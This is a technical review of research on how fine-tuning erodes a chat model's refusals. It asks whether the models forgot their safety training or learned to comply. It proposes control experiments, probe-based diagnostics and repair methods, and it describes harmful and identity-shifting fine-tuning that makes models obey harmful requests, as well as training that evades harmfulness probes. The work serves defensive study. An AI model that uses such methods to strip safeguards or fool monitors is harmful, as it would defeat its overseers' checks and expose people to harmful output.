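In the behavioural tests, when one of Tian and colleagues' models did begin with a refusal, it usually went on to give harmful content. It may only have lost a habit of finishing refusals. But Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which had never had safety training, by starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The models still finished the refusal, and harmful compliance fell to 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma. If the base of Tian and colleagues' model does the same, losing safety training can't explain why the fine-tuned version carried on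 with harmful content.

If a fine-tuned model complies with more harmful requests than its pretrained base, reversion to the base can't fully explain the change. The model may have learned to comply, or fine-tuning could have damaged refusals it acquired in pretraining. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing several models from one family. No one appears to have published the full comparison.

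The comparison would start with a plain assistant, made by training the base model on harmless requests and answers, with no refusals, until it follows instructions as well as the chat model. The tester would then fine-tune some copies of the plain assistant and the chat model on the suspect data and others on the same amount of harmless data, using identical settings and the same chat format.

| Starting model | Further training | What its compliance rate would show |
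|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | None | The level to expect if safety training disappeared completely |
| Plain assistant | Harmless data | Whether fine-tuning also damages refusals from pretraining |
| Plain assistant | Suspect data | What the suspect data teach a model with no safety training to lose |
| Chat model | Harmless data | How much safety training any fine-tuning removes |
| Chat model | Suspect data | The result to explain |

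Suppose the plain assistant complied with 60% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 62% after fine-tuning on harmless data, and 90% after fine-tuning on the suspect data. The suspect data would then have taught it to comply, and if the fine-tuned chat model complied with 88%, the cause would probably be the same. If the plain assistant instead reached only 61% after the suspect data and the chat model rose to 58%, the loss of safety training would explain nearly all of the chat model's increase.

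With 330 requests, differences of less than about 7 points between two models would be too small to interpret. Each training run would also need to be repeated with several random seeds. Olmo would be a good model family because its checkpoints are published. The plain assistant's training answers should come from people or from a model without safety training, since answers written by an ordinary chat model could include some of its refusals.

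## Testing how easily refusals come back

An easier test than training several base models for comparison is to retrain the fine-tuned model on a few refusals and measure how quickly it starts refusing again. If fine-tuning had erased the ability to refuse, the model should need roughly as much training to regain it as it needed to acquire it. If a handful of examples is enough, the ability was probably still there, and fine-tuning had only stopped the model from using it. The test is popular because it is simple, but it needs several controls before researchers can conclude much about refusals from it.

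### Ten examples in each direction

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "spurious forgetting", repeated the identity-shifting experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested the model with AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, and counted every response that wasn't a refusal as unsafe. The original model refused every request, but after ten passes through the ten identity-shifting examples, it refused only 0.2% of the requests.

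They then took ten harmful requests from a different dataset, had the original model write refusals to them, and trained the altered model on the requests and refusals for ten passes. After this training, it refused 99.2% of the AdvBench requests. Zheng and colleagues argue that ten examples could hardly have erased safety training on more than 100,000 examples.

The recovery is more impressive because the test requests addressed the model as an obedient agent, as the identity-shifting examples had, but the ten repair requests did not. The new refusals therefore carried over to prompts that used the role from the earlier training.

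Refusals also return quickly after ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 ordinary examples. Fifty safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 ordinary ones.

But in the Llama-2 experiment, getting the model to comply with harmful requests and getting it to refuse them again each took ten examples and ten gradient steps, at the same learning rate. If ten steps can teach a model to comply, ten more can presumably teach it to refuse, whether or not any of the old refusals survived.

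### Facts that a model cannot guess

Zheng and colleagues have much better evidence for spurious forgetting of facts. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They taught it to answer questions about these people, and then the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

Within 150 steps of training on the second task, the model's accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out how much the model had retained, researchers saved snapshots of it throughout training, retrained each one on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The snapshot from step 150 recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and the one from the end of the second task, after 62,500 steps, still recovered to 96%.

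This test works because a model can't infer one person's university from another's. Retraining on half of the questions can teach the model how to answer, but it can't supply the answers to the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on that half.

They also saw an ability return without any retraining on it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, including classifying the tone of statements about monetary policy. Its score on that task was 71% at first, dropped to 0% after the model trained on science questions, and rose to 62% after it trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic problems can't have taught it to classify these statements, so most of the ability must have survived. Recall recovered similarly in the experiments by Palit and colleagues, where a shift common to all the old facts had hidden them.

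### What there is to remember in a refusal

Zheng and colleagues summarise their view as

$$\text{task performance}=\text{task alignment}+\text{underlying knowledge}$$

"Task alignment" here means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task and is unrelated to human values. A product would fit the results better than a sum, because a model that knows all the facts but can't apply them scores close to zero.

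With refusals, it is much less clear what the knowledge is. It might be the ability to recognize harm, but base models already have that. If so, safety training added only the readiness to act on that recognition, which belongs to the first term. A model that lost this readiness would have lost everything safety training gave it, so calling the loss "spurious" would be misleading.

The knowledge might instead be the developer's particular rules, such as whether to write political campaign material or give personal financial advice. A model is less likely to guess these rules, so they are more like the invented biographies. A score on AdvBench can't show whether the rules survived, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, whereas no single answer would do well on the biography questions.

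A closer copy of the biography test would check whether the original model's mistakes come back. One of the ten refusals in the Llama-2 repair was such a mistake. The model declined to explain how to evict a tenant legally, apparently because it misread the question as being about illegal eviction. A tester could retrain the fine-tuned model on ten proper refusals, then do the same with a model that never had safety training. If only the fine-tuned model then made the same odd mistakes as the original on unrelated subjects, those mistakes must have survived in its weights.

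Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes a way to tell the two kinds of forgetting apart without retraining. The method classifies forgetting as spurious if the model's internal representations of the old task have moved less than a set distance but its first output token is now wrong. Wang reports 86% to 91% accuracy. But the method might classify almost any loss of refusals as spurious, because fine-tuned models usually keep their representation of harm.

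### Comparing the speed with a base model's

Fast recovery of refusals is evidence that safety training survived only if a model that never had any would learn to refuse more slowly. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) comes closest to testing this. They trained base models on about 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with or without 100 added refusals of unsafe requests. The table gives their results with instructions from the Dolly dataset. The last column shows results on harmless requests that sound alarming.

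| Base model | Refuses AdvBench, without → with the 100 refusals | Refuses HarmBench, a harder set | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% → 97% | 23% → 72% | 6% → 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% → 99% | 23% → 73% | 7% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% → 99% | 16% → 74% | 6% → 9% |

On AdvBench, these models ended up about as safe as the repaired Llama-2, even though they had no earlier safety training to recover. But the experiment never used fewer than 100 refusals, so it doesn't show what effect ten would have had. The gap between the two sets of harmful requests also suggests that AdvBench is too easy a test to distinguish a thorough recovery from a partial one.

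Training did not even need to pair refusals with harmful requests. An and colleagues trained other copies on the answers alone, without the requests. With 100 refusals among the answers, Gemma-2-9B refused 70% of harmful requests on average and 16% of harmless ones, in the version based on Alpaca. The training data did not show which requests the refusals answered, so the model must have relied on pretraining to decide when to refuse. The team also put four sample answers, including one refusal, in a base model's prompt without changing its weights. The model handled unsafe requests about as well as it did when the prompt also included the matching requests.

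Since a base model knows so much already, the speed of recovery should be compared with the speed at which a similar model without safety training learns to refuse. The best comparison is probably the plain assistant described earlier, after fine-tuning on the same suspect data. The tester would give both models growing numbers of refusals and record how many each needs to reach a chosen refusal rate. The saving is

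$$S=1-\frac{n_{\text{chat}}}{n_{\text{plain}}}$$

where *n* is the number of refusals needed. If the former chat model needs 10 and the plain assistant needs 50, the saving is 80%, and a good deal of the safety training has probably survived. If the plain assistant needs 12, the saving is only 17%, and nearly all of the speed comes from pretraining or from how easy refusing is to learn. The two models should start from similar refusal rates, because a model that already refuses a third of harmful requests has less to learn.

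### Over-refusal and unseen kinds of harm

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues found that after repair with a single refusal, some models complied with fewer harmful requests than they had originally. Mistral-7B complied with 23.6% of harmful requests originally, 98.5% after training on harmful examples, and 16.4% after the repair. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12.1%, 98.8% and 10.0%. The repaired models complied less than the originals in every setting the team tried. A repair that only uncovered the old refusals should have returned the models to their original rates, so they must have learned something new, at least in part.

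Zhang and colleagues chose the single refusal from 256 candidates with a procedure that favoured examples bringing the model's answers to harmful requests closer to the original model's. A refusal picked at random might give a weaker result.

The subject of the refusals also matters. A refusal about illegal activity cut a Llama-2 model's compliance with harmful requests from 95.2% to 0.6%, but one about malware cut it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice only to 15.2%. General refusals cut it to 0.3% or less. A tester should therefore retrain on a few kinds of harm and report the results for the other kinds separately, because refusals that come back only on the trained subjects look newly learned rather than recovered.

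The repaired models did as well as before on general tests of knowledge and conversation, so they weren't simply refusing everything. But these tests contain few borderline requests, so they could miss a moderate rise in over-refusal. The saving described above should be measured at a fixed rate of false refusals. Otherwise, a model that just refuses more requests of every kind will appear to have recovered quickly.

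### Learned compliance can disappear just as fast

Learned behaviour isn't hard to remove, so a quick recovery doesn't count against learned compliance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only 35 steps to remove almost all of GPT-4o's misalignment. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the repair took at most ten passes whether the model had trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. Since the speed of recovery hardly depends on how much harmful data the model saw, it is unlikely to show how much the model learned from that data.

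Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, though they studied biased and toxic answers rather than refusals. They trained LLaMA-7B on safe examples, then on a mixture that was half unsafe, then on safe examples again. On a scale where 0 means no preference for stereotypes, the model's bias rose from 0.00 to 0.57 after the unsafe mixture and returned to 0.01 after the second round of safe training. During that last round, its score on ordinary reading questions fell only from 82.4 to 75.7.

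To compare what the model forgot, they measured

$$r(t)=s\big(f(x,\theta_0),y\big)-s\big(f(x,\theta_t),y\big)$$

where *f* is the model's answer to a training prompt *x*, *y* is the answer it had learned, θ₀ and θ_t are the weights before the repair and after *t* steps of it, and *s* is the share of words that two answers have in common. The unsafe answers disappeared considerably faster than the others. This difference grew with the size of the model, and the smallest one, a version of GPT-2, did not show it.

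This is probably because the safe examples directly contradicted the unsafe ones. The safe examples taught the model to say that the answer was unknown where the unsafe ones had taught it to pick a stereotype. When the safe examples dealt with a different kind of safety, the unsafe answers faded no faster than the rest. Refusals of harmful requests also directly contradict learned compliance, so we should expect them to overwrite it quickly.

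Answer length needs controlling here too, as it did for the realignment in *An Emergent Mirage*. Refusals are usually much shorter than the answers they replace, so a model might learn only to be brief and still appear to have recovered its caution. Training a second copy on short, helpful answers to harmless questions would show how much of the apparent recovery comes from brevity.

### Bringing refusals back without teaching them

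Any retraining on refusals can teach a model to refuse as well as uncover refusals it had already learned, so refusals that return without retraining would be better evidence that the earlier learning survived. Guo and colleagues started each answer with an apology. In a Llama model with a little extra safety training, this cut harmful compliance after ordinary fine-tuning from 85.7% to 34.9%. In one with much more safety training, it cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They reason that an apology contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept its own.

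That conclusion is too strong, because base models also finish a refusal once someone has started it. The difference between the two Llama models is more interesting because it suggests that extra safety training left something behind that the apology could reactivate, although that might only be a stronger tendency to finish refusals.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes switching off neurons instead. R1, a model trained to reason step by step, had become less safe, and switching off the neurons most involved in reasoning restored its safe behaviour. This method involves no training on refusals, so it gives better evidence that refusals had survived the newer training. But a model that has lost some reasoning ability may also be worse at carrying out harmful requests, so a tester should count real refusals separately from failed attempts.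 The tester should also check whether switching off the same number of other neurons has the same effect.

### Whether the compliance returns

The same test applies to the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour comes back faster than the model first learned it, the repair hid it without erasing it. Zhao, Deng and colleagues alternated between biased and unbiased training, with 2,000 steps of each. The bias returned as soon as the model saw the biased data again, and it grew stronger over the cycles. Some of this must be fresh learning, since the examples were the same each time, but the immediate return suggests the model had kept much of what it learned.

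A gentler version uses only harmless data. The tester fine-tunes the repaired model a little more and checks whether it starts complying again. The original chat model needs the same training, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals in models that never learned to comply. With *C* as the harmful compliance rate, the relapse is

$$\big(C^{\text{after}}_{\text{repaired}}-C^{\text{before}}_{\text{repaired}}\big)-\big(C^{\text{after}}_{\text{original}}-C^{\text{before}}_{\text{original}}\big)$$

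If the repaired model's rate rises from 1% to 21% and the original model's rises from 1% to 16%, only 5 points of the repaired model's 20-point increase count as relapse.

This correction can remove the whole effect. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines a different problem, in which models follow cues in a prompt when they shouldn't. Gemma models trained to stop doing this lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement after 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning. But the original model also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning, and subtracting its increase left every Gemma result within the noise.

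A relapse that remains after the correction may still not be due to learned compliance. Training on ten refusals may give weaker protection than the original safety training, whether or not the model has learned to comply. To check this, the tester can teach the same ten refusals to a plain assistant that has never seen the suspect data, then give it the same harmless training. If its refusals fade just as fast, the relapse is not evidence of learned compliance.

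Before any further training, the repaired model should also be tested on prompts that resemble the suspect data, because such prompts still brought out misalignment in the model that Dubiński and colleagues repaired. The Llama-2 model repaired with ten refusals passed this test, since the prompts used to evaluate it contained the cue from its training. This is some evidence that refusal had replaced obedience even where obedience should have been strongest, but it doesn't show whether the model recovered its old refusals or learned new ones.

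## Reaching a diagnosis: one model made unsafe in two ways

Any one of these tests can mislead, so a diagnosis should combine several. The best worked example is still a 2024 study in which Leong and colleagues made the same chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, unsafe in two ways and then looked for differences. The model is old and newer ones may fail differently, but the comparison is unusually direct.

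### Two models with the same score

One copy of the model was trained on ten harmful requests with answers written by a model that had no safeguards. The other was trained on the ten identity-shifting examples from Qi and colleagues. GPT-4 rated both copies' answers about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, and gave about 75% of them the worst score.

The scores hardly changed when the team left out the system prompts used in training, so the obedience evidently didn't depend on them. The original identity-shifting experiment had left open whether the obedience depended on cues from training, because every test repeated those cues. This result only partly answers that question, since the wording of the requests can also act as a cue.

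Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages: the model recognises that a request is harmful, opens its answer with a refusal, and completes the refusal. They tested each stage separately, mostly with 110 short harmful requests that they wrote themselves because existing requests often mixed several intentions.

### Recognition

To find out where recognition happens, they paired 55 harmful requests with harmless versions that differed by only a few words. They ran the original model on a harmless version, replaced one of its activations with the matching one from the harmful version, and measured how far the model moved from "Sure" towards "Sorry". Information about the harmful words had reached the last token of the prompt by about layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

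They then built a probe for each layer of the original model from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt and left out the usual constant term. They applied these probes unchanged to the two unsafe models. In the identity-shifted model, the probes worked about as well as in the original at every layer. In the model trained on harmful examples, they worked well from layer 14 through layer 19 but much worse after that. This model's middle layers still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the failure came in later layers.

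Training on harmful examples also moved the activations much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while identity-shifting moved them about equally far for both. Leong and colleagues conclude that identity-shifting moved the activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. The distances alone don't establish this, because a uniform shift along that direction would also move both groups equally. But the probe has no constant term to offset such a shift, so a large one would probably have changed which requests it classified as harmful.

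The late probes may not measure recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a probe fitted there may detect an upcoming refusal. If so, the drop after layer 19 means that the model was no longer about to refuse, which is a different failure from no longer recognizing what is harmful.

### First words

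For the second stage, Leong and colleagues compared the scores, or logits, each model gave to common first words before and after fine-tuning. They averaged over the words whose scores had changed by more than 1.

| Average change in score | Harmful examples | Identity-shifting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry" | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here" | +4.1 | +3.9 |

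It is tempting to conclude that both models learned to comply equally strongly and that the first also lost more of its refusals. However, adding the same number to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gap between the two groups affects what the model says. The gap moved by 11.1 in the first model and 7.8 in the second. Since the odds between two words depend exponentially on the difference in their scores, these changes multiply the odds of a compliant opening by roughly

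$$e^{11.1}\approx 66{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{7.8}\approx 2{,}400$$

If the original model had favoured a refusal by 1,000 to 1, the first model would favour compliance by about 66 to 1 and the second by 2.4 to 1. This illustration is rough because the averages cover only words that changed a lot. But it suggests the identity-shifted model was closer to refusing, even though the two models had nearly the same harmfulness score.

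The words that gained most reflect the training data. After training on harmful examples, the biggest gain was for "1", which starts a numbered list. After training on identity-shifting examples, it was for fragments that probably begin a promise to carry out the instruction. Each model had therefore learned a way of answering from its examples, which a loss of refusals alone would not explain.

Leong and colleagues also traced which parts of the network caused the changes. In both models, the last layer and the attention mechanisms after layer 23 raised the scores of compliant words enough to overwhelm the refusal signal from earlier layers. Only the model trained on harmful examples also lowered the scores of refusal words substantially in layers 18 to 23. The probes for that model began to fail in the same layers, so the two findings may reflect the same change.

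### Finishing a refusal

In the third test, the researchers supplied the beginning of a refusal and let the model continue. They took these openings from the original model's own refusals and cut them to different lengths. Llama Guard 2 then judged the completed answers. The results are given as

$$\text{normalised unsafe rate}=\frac{\text{unsafe answers with a supplied refusal}}{\text{unsafe answers without one}}$$

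After 50 tokens of refusal, this rate was still around 50% for both models. The identity-shifted model generally did worse, and adding Llama-2's standard safety instructions helped only a little.

The model with more intact recognition did worse, so damaged recognition can't be the main reason for failing to finish a refusal. A general disposition to obey explains this better, because it could keep pushing the model towards the user's request after the first few words.

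Reversion to the base model doesn't explain the failure either. In the 2024 results from Qi, Panda and colleagues, the Llama-2 base model had a normalised rate of only about 3% after a short supplied refusal. The requests and judges were different, but that probably doesn't explain a gap between 3% and 50%. A stronger test would give the same openings to a base model fine-tuned on the same data.

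### Old probes and new ones

Leong and colleagues found the drop after layer 19 by reusing the original model's probes. Tian and colleagues later trained new probes for models trained on harmful data, and these still worked in the late layers. The two results may not conflict, because new probes can find the information wherever it has moved within a layer.

Other experiments show that old and new probes can give very different results. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model to lower its score on a fixed harmfulness probe. Training shifted the activations for harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, moving the harmful ones to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The probe stopped flagging them, but the model still produced harmful answers. A new probe still separated the two groups in Llama 3 8B, with an AUC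 of 0.90 compared with 0.89 before training. This is an extreme case because the training directly targeted the probe.

Further training can make a probe inaccurate even when it doesn't target the probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information was still fully recoverable. A different training objective in the paper made newly trained probes lose accuracy too, which is better evidence that the information was gone.

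However, old probes often still work after much heavier training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to reasoning models fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.011 on the main test. Leong and colleagues' late probes failed after only ten harmful examples, so those examples probably affected the refusal pathway in particular.

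The comparison isn't exact, because Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each request and used no chat template. The choice of token positions may matter a great deal. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how training changes a model's judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models, Laubrock swapped activations between the versions before and after a stage of training. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the answers, while swapping them at the tokens of the text itself did not. The same swap between the original and fine-tuned Llama-2 models could show whether harmful training changed how the model represents a request or only how it uses that representation.

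A new late probe can also succeed even if the model no longer uses the signal it finds. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a signal from layer 14 usually remains available at layer 25 unless something cancels it. The same kind of damage could therefore produce both the late drop and Tian and colleagues' high scores.

### What the two models probably learned

The identity-shifted model seems to have learned to obey while its recognition stayed intact. The old probes work throughout the network, and the refusal signal is still there, but a stronger push towards compliance outweighs it. In the toy model, this corresponds to a general shift towards compliance. Ten refusals can repair identity-shifting, which is consistent with this diagnosis because learned compliance can also disappear quickly.

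The model trained on harmful examples also learned to comply, but it lost part of the path from recognition to refusal too. The content of the data probably taught it to suppress refusals, so calling this loss "forgetting" would be premature. The identity-shifted model had also trained on only ten examples and kept that path, so brief training alone was not enough to cause the damage. The activations also changed most on harmful requests, which were what the training examples contained. A copy trained on ten harmless examples would be a better control than the identity-shifted model.

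Leong and colleagues did not run that control, test the base model, train new probes on the unsafe models, measure over-refusal, or try to restore refusals. They also did not ask either model questions unrelated to harmful requests, so we don't know whether either had also acquired a harmful character.

Qi, Panda and colleagues later found that the same chat model, fine-tuned on 100 examples of either kind, complied with more harmful requests than its base model did. This supports learned compliance in both cases. The diagnosis of obedience is still provisional, because nobody tested whether the identity-shifted model would also follow foolish but harmless instructions.

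### An order for the tests

The tests that take the least work should come first because they may make the others unnecessary. Retraining should come last because its results depend most on having the right controls.

1. **Measure the noise.** Ask the original model every question twice and compare the two sets of answers. Kaplan calls this a null test, since the true difference is zero. Kaplan also calculates that a test reliably detects only changes of at least 2.8 standard errors. With 330 independent requests per model and compliance near 50%, that is about 11 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many requests.
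2. **Measure harmful compliance.** Score whole answers and count refusals, useless answers and harmful answers separately. If compliance has not risen, go straight to the questions on other matters, because a harmful character can exist alongside working refusals.
3. **Make the controls.** Fine-tune one copy of the original model on harmless data of the same kind and amount. If a base model is available, make a plain assistant without safety training and fine-tune a copy of it on the suspect data. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
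4. **Test behaviour more widely.** Try prompts with and without cues from the training data, supplied refusals, tasks that lack necessary information, and questions on other matters. Test a reasoning model with its reasoning both on and off.
5. **Look inside.** Apply the original probes with their original thresholds, then train new ones. Steer the model towards refusal and measure how many harmless requests it refuses.
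6. **Try to restore refusals.** Work on a copy, and give the same refusals to the plain assistant that trained on the suspect data.

Someone without access to the weights can do the first two steps and most of the fourth. That may be enough to detect obedience or a harmful character, but it will rarely show whether a model has lost its refusals or learned to answer harmful requests.

The table matches patterns of results to diagnoses. Results rarely fit a single row perfectly. The last column of each row gives a result that should make the tester reconsider that diagnosis.

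| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies no more than the plain assistant does, the copy tuned on harmless data complies almost as much, and the model usually finishes a supplied refusal | Loss of refusals | The suspect data also make the plain assistant much more compliant |
| The model complies more than both controls and gives harmful content after a supplied refusal, but behaves normally elsewhere | Learned to answer harmful requests | The plain assistant hardly changes after training on the suspect data |
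| The model also follows foolish or incomplete instructions, especially with cues from training, and the old probes still work | Learned to obey | The copy tuned on harmless data follows them just as often |
| The model gives malicious answers to harmless questions, whether or not it refuses harmful requests | Learned a harmful character | The answers are incoherent, or the plain assistant gives them as often before seeing the suspect data |
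| The copy tuned on harmless data loses many refusals, but the suspect model complies far more than that copy and the plain assistant | Mixed | The gap disappears when the training runs use different seeds |
| The model complies less than the plain assistant and the other controls are missing, or the differences are within the noise | Undecided | Any of the patterns above appears in a larger test |

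The result will often be "undecided", which is better than a guess if the choice of repair depends on the answer. The model that Leong and colleagues trained on harmful examples would fall between the second row and "mixed", because they had no control model trained on harmless examples to show how much damage any training would have caused.

### Common errors

A probe that scores well on familiar data may not work on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on new kinds of data. A useful check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the requests. If the classifier does as well, the probe may only be detecting vocabulary. Tsatsos's probes beat a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC when safe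 and unsafe requests shared the same alarming words, but by as little as 0.03 on another set.

Counting alarming words in the answers is just as unreliable. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning greatly reduced refusals in every model tested, while a harm score based on keywords fell in some models and stayed the same in another. A tester who relied on that score could conclude the fine-tuning had done no damage.

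Testers can also mistake a change in sampling for a change in the model. Fraser and colleagues tested models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks others. Their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7. When they repeated the test at that temperature, results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Testers should therefore use the same temperature for every model. Repeating the test only on the original would underestimate how much the fine-tuned models' results vary.

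Finally, a diagnosis can depend on when in training someone makes it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret them in a prompt until much later. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

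Their explanation is that the training data push the behaviour steadily in one direction, while the internal representations drift through random noise. If each step moves the weights by about the learning rate η, a steady push covers a distance of ηt in *t* steps, but random steps cover only about η√t. The times needed to cover a distance *D* are therefore

$$t_{\text{behaviour}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{representation}}\approx\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

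If the first change took 100 steps, the second would take about 10,000 to cover the same distance. Halving the learning rate would double the number of steps for the first change and quadruple it for the second. Refusals may not follow the same rule, but a model that still recognises harm after a short fine-tuning run could lose that ability in a much longer run on the same data. If the developer saved snapshots during training, an early one and a late one are worth testing.

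## Remedies that assume refusals were forgotten

Most methods for keeping or restoring refusals come from older work on catastrophic forgetting. Many of them act during fine-tuning, so a developer with a damaged model has to fine-tune the original chat model again with the protection in place. Replay and weight restoration can also repair a model after fine-tuning.

Several of these methods reduce harmful compliance to a few percent. Some of them also work when the fine-tuning data teach a model to comply, so their success doesn't confirm that refusals were forgotten.

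### What each method protects

The simplest form of replay adds refusals of harmful requests to the user's data. Another form, output matching, stores the scores *z* that the original chat model gave to every possible next word on a set of safety examples. It then penalises the new model for departing from them. Alssum and colleagues write the loss as

$$L=L_{\text{user}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

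where *f* gives the new model's scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Plain replay trains the model to give an answer that someone has supplied. Output matching trains it to go on answering as it did before, including where it answered badly.

Elastic weight consolidation protects individual weights instead:

$$L=L_{\text{user}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

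Here F_i estimates how sensitive the loss on the safety examples is to weight *i*, so the penalty is heaviest on changes to the weights that matter most to refusals. A related method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's last hidden state on the user's own data. It needs no safety examples, but it protects refusals only indirectly, since the user's data may contain no harmful requests.

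Projection removes the part of an update that would damage refusals. One version compares the gradient *g* on the user's data with the gradient on stored safety examples. If they conflict, it replaces *g* with

$$g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

A small step then hardly changes the loss on the stored examples, though damage can still build up over many steps as the gradients change direction.

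Weight restoration happens after training. For example, for each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of the two changes that safety training and fine-tuning made to the base model.

| Method | What it assumes about the loss |
|---|---|
| Replay of refusals | The model stopped refusing for lack of practice |
| Output matching | The original model's behaviour was worth keeping, and a sample of it is enough to preserve the rest |
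| Weight penalty | Refusals depend on particular weights, which drifted |
| Frozen layers | Refusals depend on particular layers, and changes elsewhere won't override them |
| Projection | The harm comes from one part of the update, which the new task can do without |
| Weight restoration | The old weights will still produce refusals alongside the new ones |

Freezing a model's weights may not preserve its refusals, since models trained with LoRA can lose their refusals even though all their original weights stay unchanged.

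*RefusalGuard* describes a more selective kind of protection. It freezes the whole model and trains small edits to its activations, with a penalty on any part of an edit that falls within a few directions linked to refusal:

$$L=L_{\text{user}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\lVert P(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2$$

The edit changes the activation *h* to *h̃*, and *P* keeps only the part of the change that lies in the refusal directions. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edits without the penalty raised harmful compliance from 7% to 41%. Harmful compliance rose to 12% with λ at 0.1 and stayed at 7% with λ at 0.5, though at 0.5 the score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. The unprotected model still had all its original weights, so the edits must have stopped the refusals from working without erasing anything. But the penalty would block such edits whether they were a side effect of the new task or something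 the examples had taught.

The safety figures also need some caution. After training on ten harmful examples, two protected models refused 97% to 99% of harmful requests, yet 21% to 35% of their replies were rated at or near the top of the harm scale. Perhaps the models opened some replies with a refusal and then complied. The tests also didn't measure over-refusal.

### Mixing refusals into the data

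Qi and colleagues tried plain replay on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, adding safety examples to each of their three kinds of fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance without safety examples | Lowest rate with them | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% | 75% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 87.3% | 13.0% | 85% |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 19.7% | 38% |

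Replay helped least with Alpaca, where forgetting seems most likely. If replay works by preventing forgetting, we would expect it to help most there. Part of the reason it helped less is that the original model already complied with 5.5% of requests under Alpaca's system prompt. But even if we count only the rise in compliance above the original rates, the safety examples removed 46% of it for Alpaca, 76% for the harmful data and 85% for the identity-shifting data.

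The comparison is not a fair test of the forgetting explanation, though, because the share of safety data differed greatly. The harmful and identity-shifting datasets were so small that a few refusals could make up a large part of the training data. Matching Alpaca's examples one for one would have taken about 50,000 refusals. The Alpaca result may therefore show only that the training data included too few refusals.

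Identity-shifting data train a model to obey, and refusals counteracted them better than anything else in the table. So replay can evidently work even when the model has forgotten nothing, by training it to do the opposite of what the new data train it to do.

### Ordinary and poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues compared more of these methods than any other study discussed here. They did their own safety training on Llama-2-7B, using 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that sounded alarming. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths, film-review sentiment or code. In some runs, harmful examples made up a tenth of the data. The replay methods could use a store of safety examples equal in size to 5% of the task data. The table gives harmful compliance rates, averaged over three sets of requests.

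| Method | Maths | Maths, 10% harmful | Code | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Output matching on safety examples | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 16.6% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Weight penalty | 44.8% | – | 8.7% | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | – | 9.3% | – |
| Plain replay | – | 5.8% | – | 7.2% |

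The weight penalty left most of the damage from maths training in place and cut the share of coding problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. One possible reason is that it treats each weight separately, so small changes in many "unimportant" weights can together still alter behaviour a lot.

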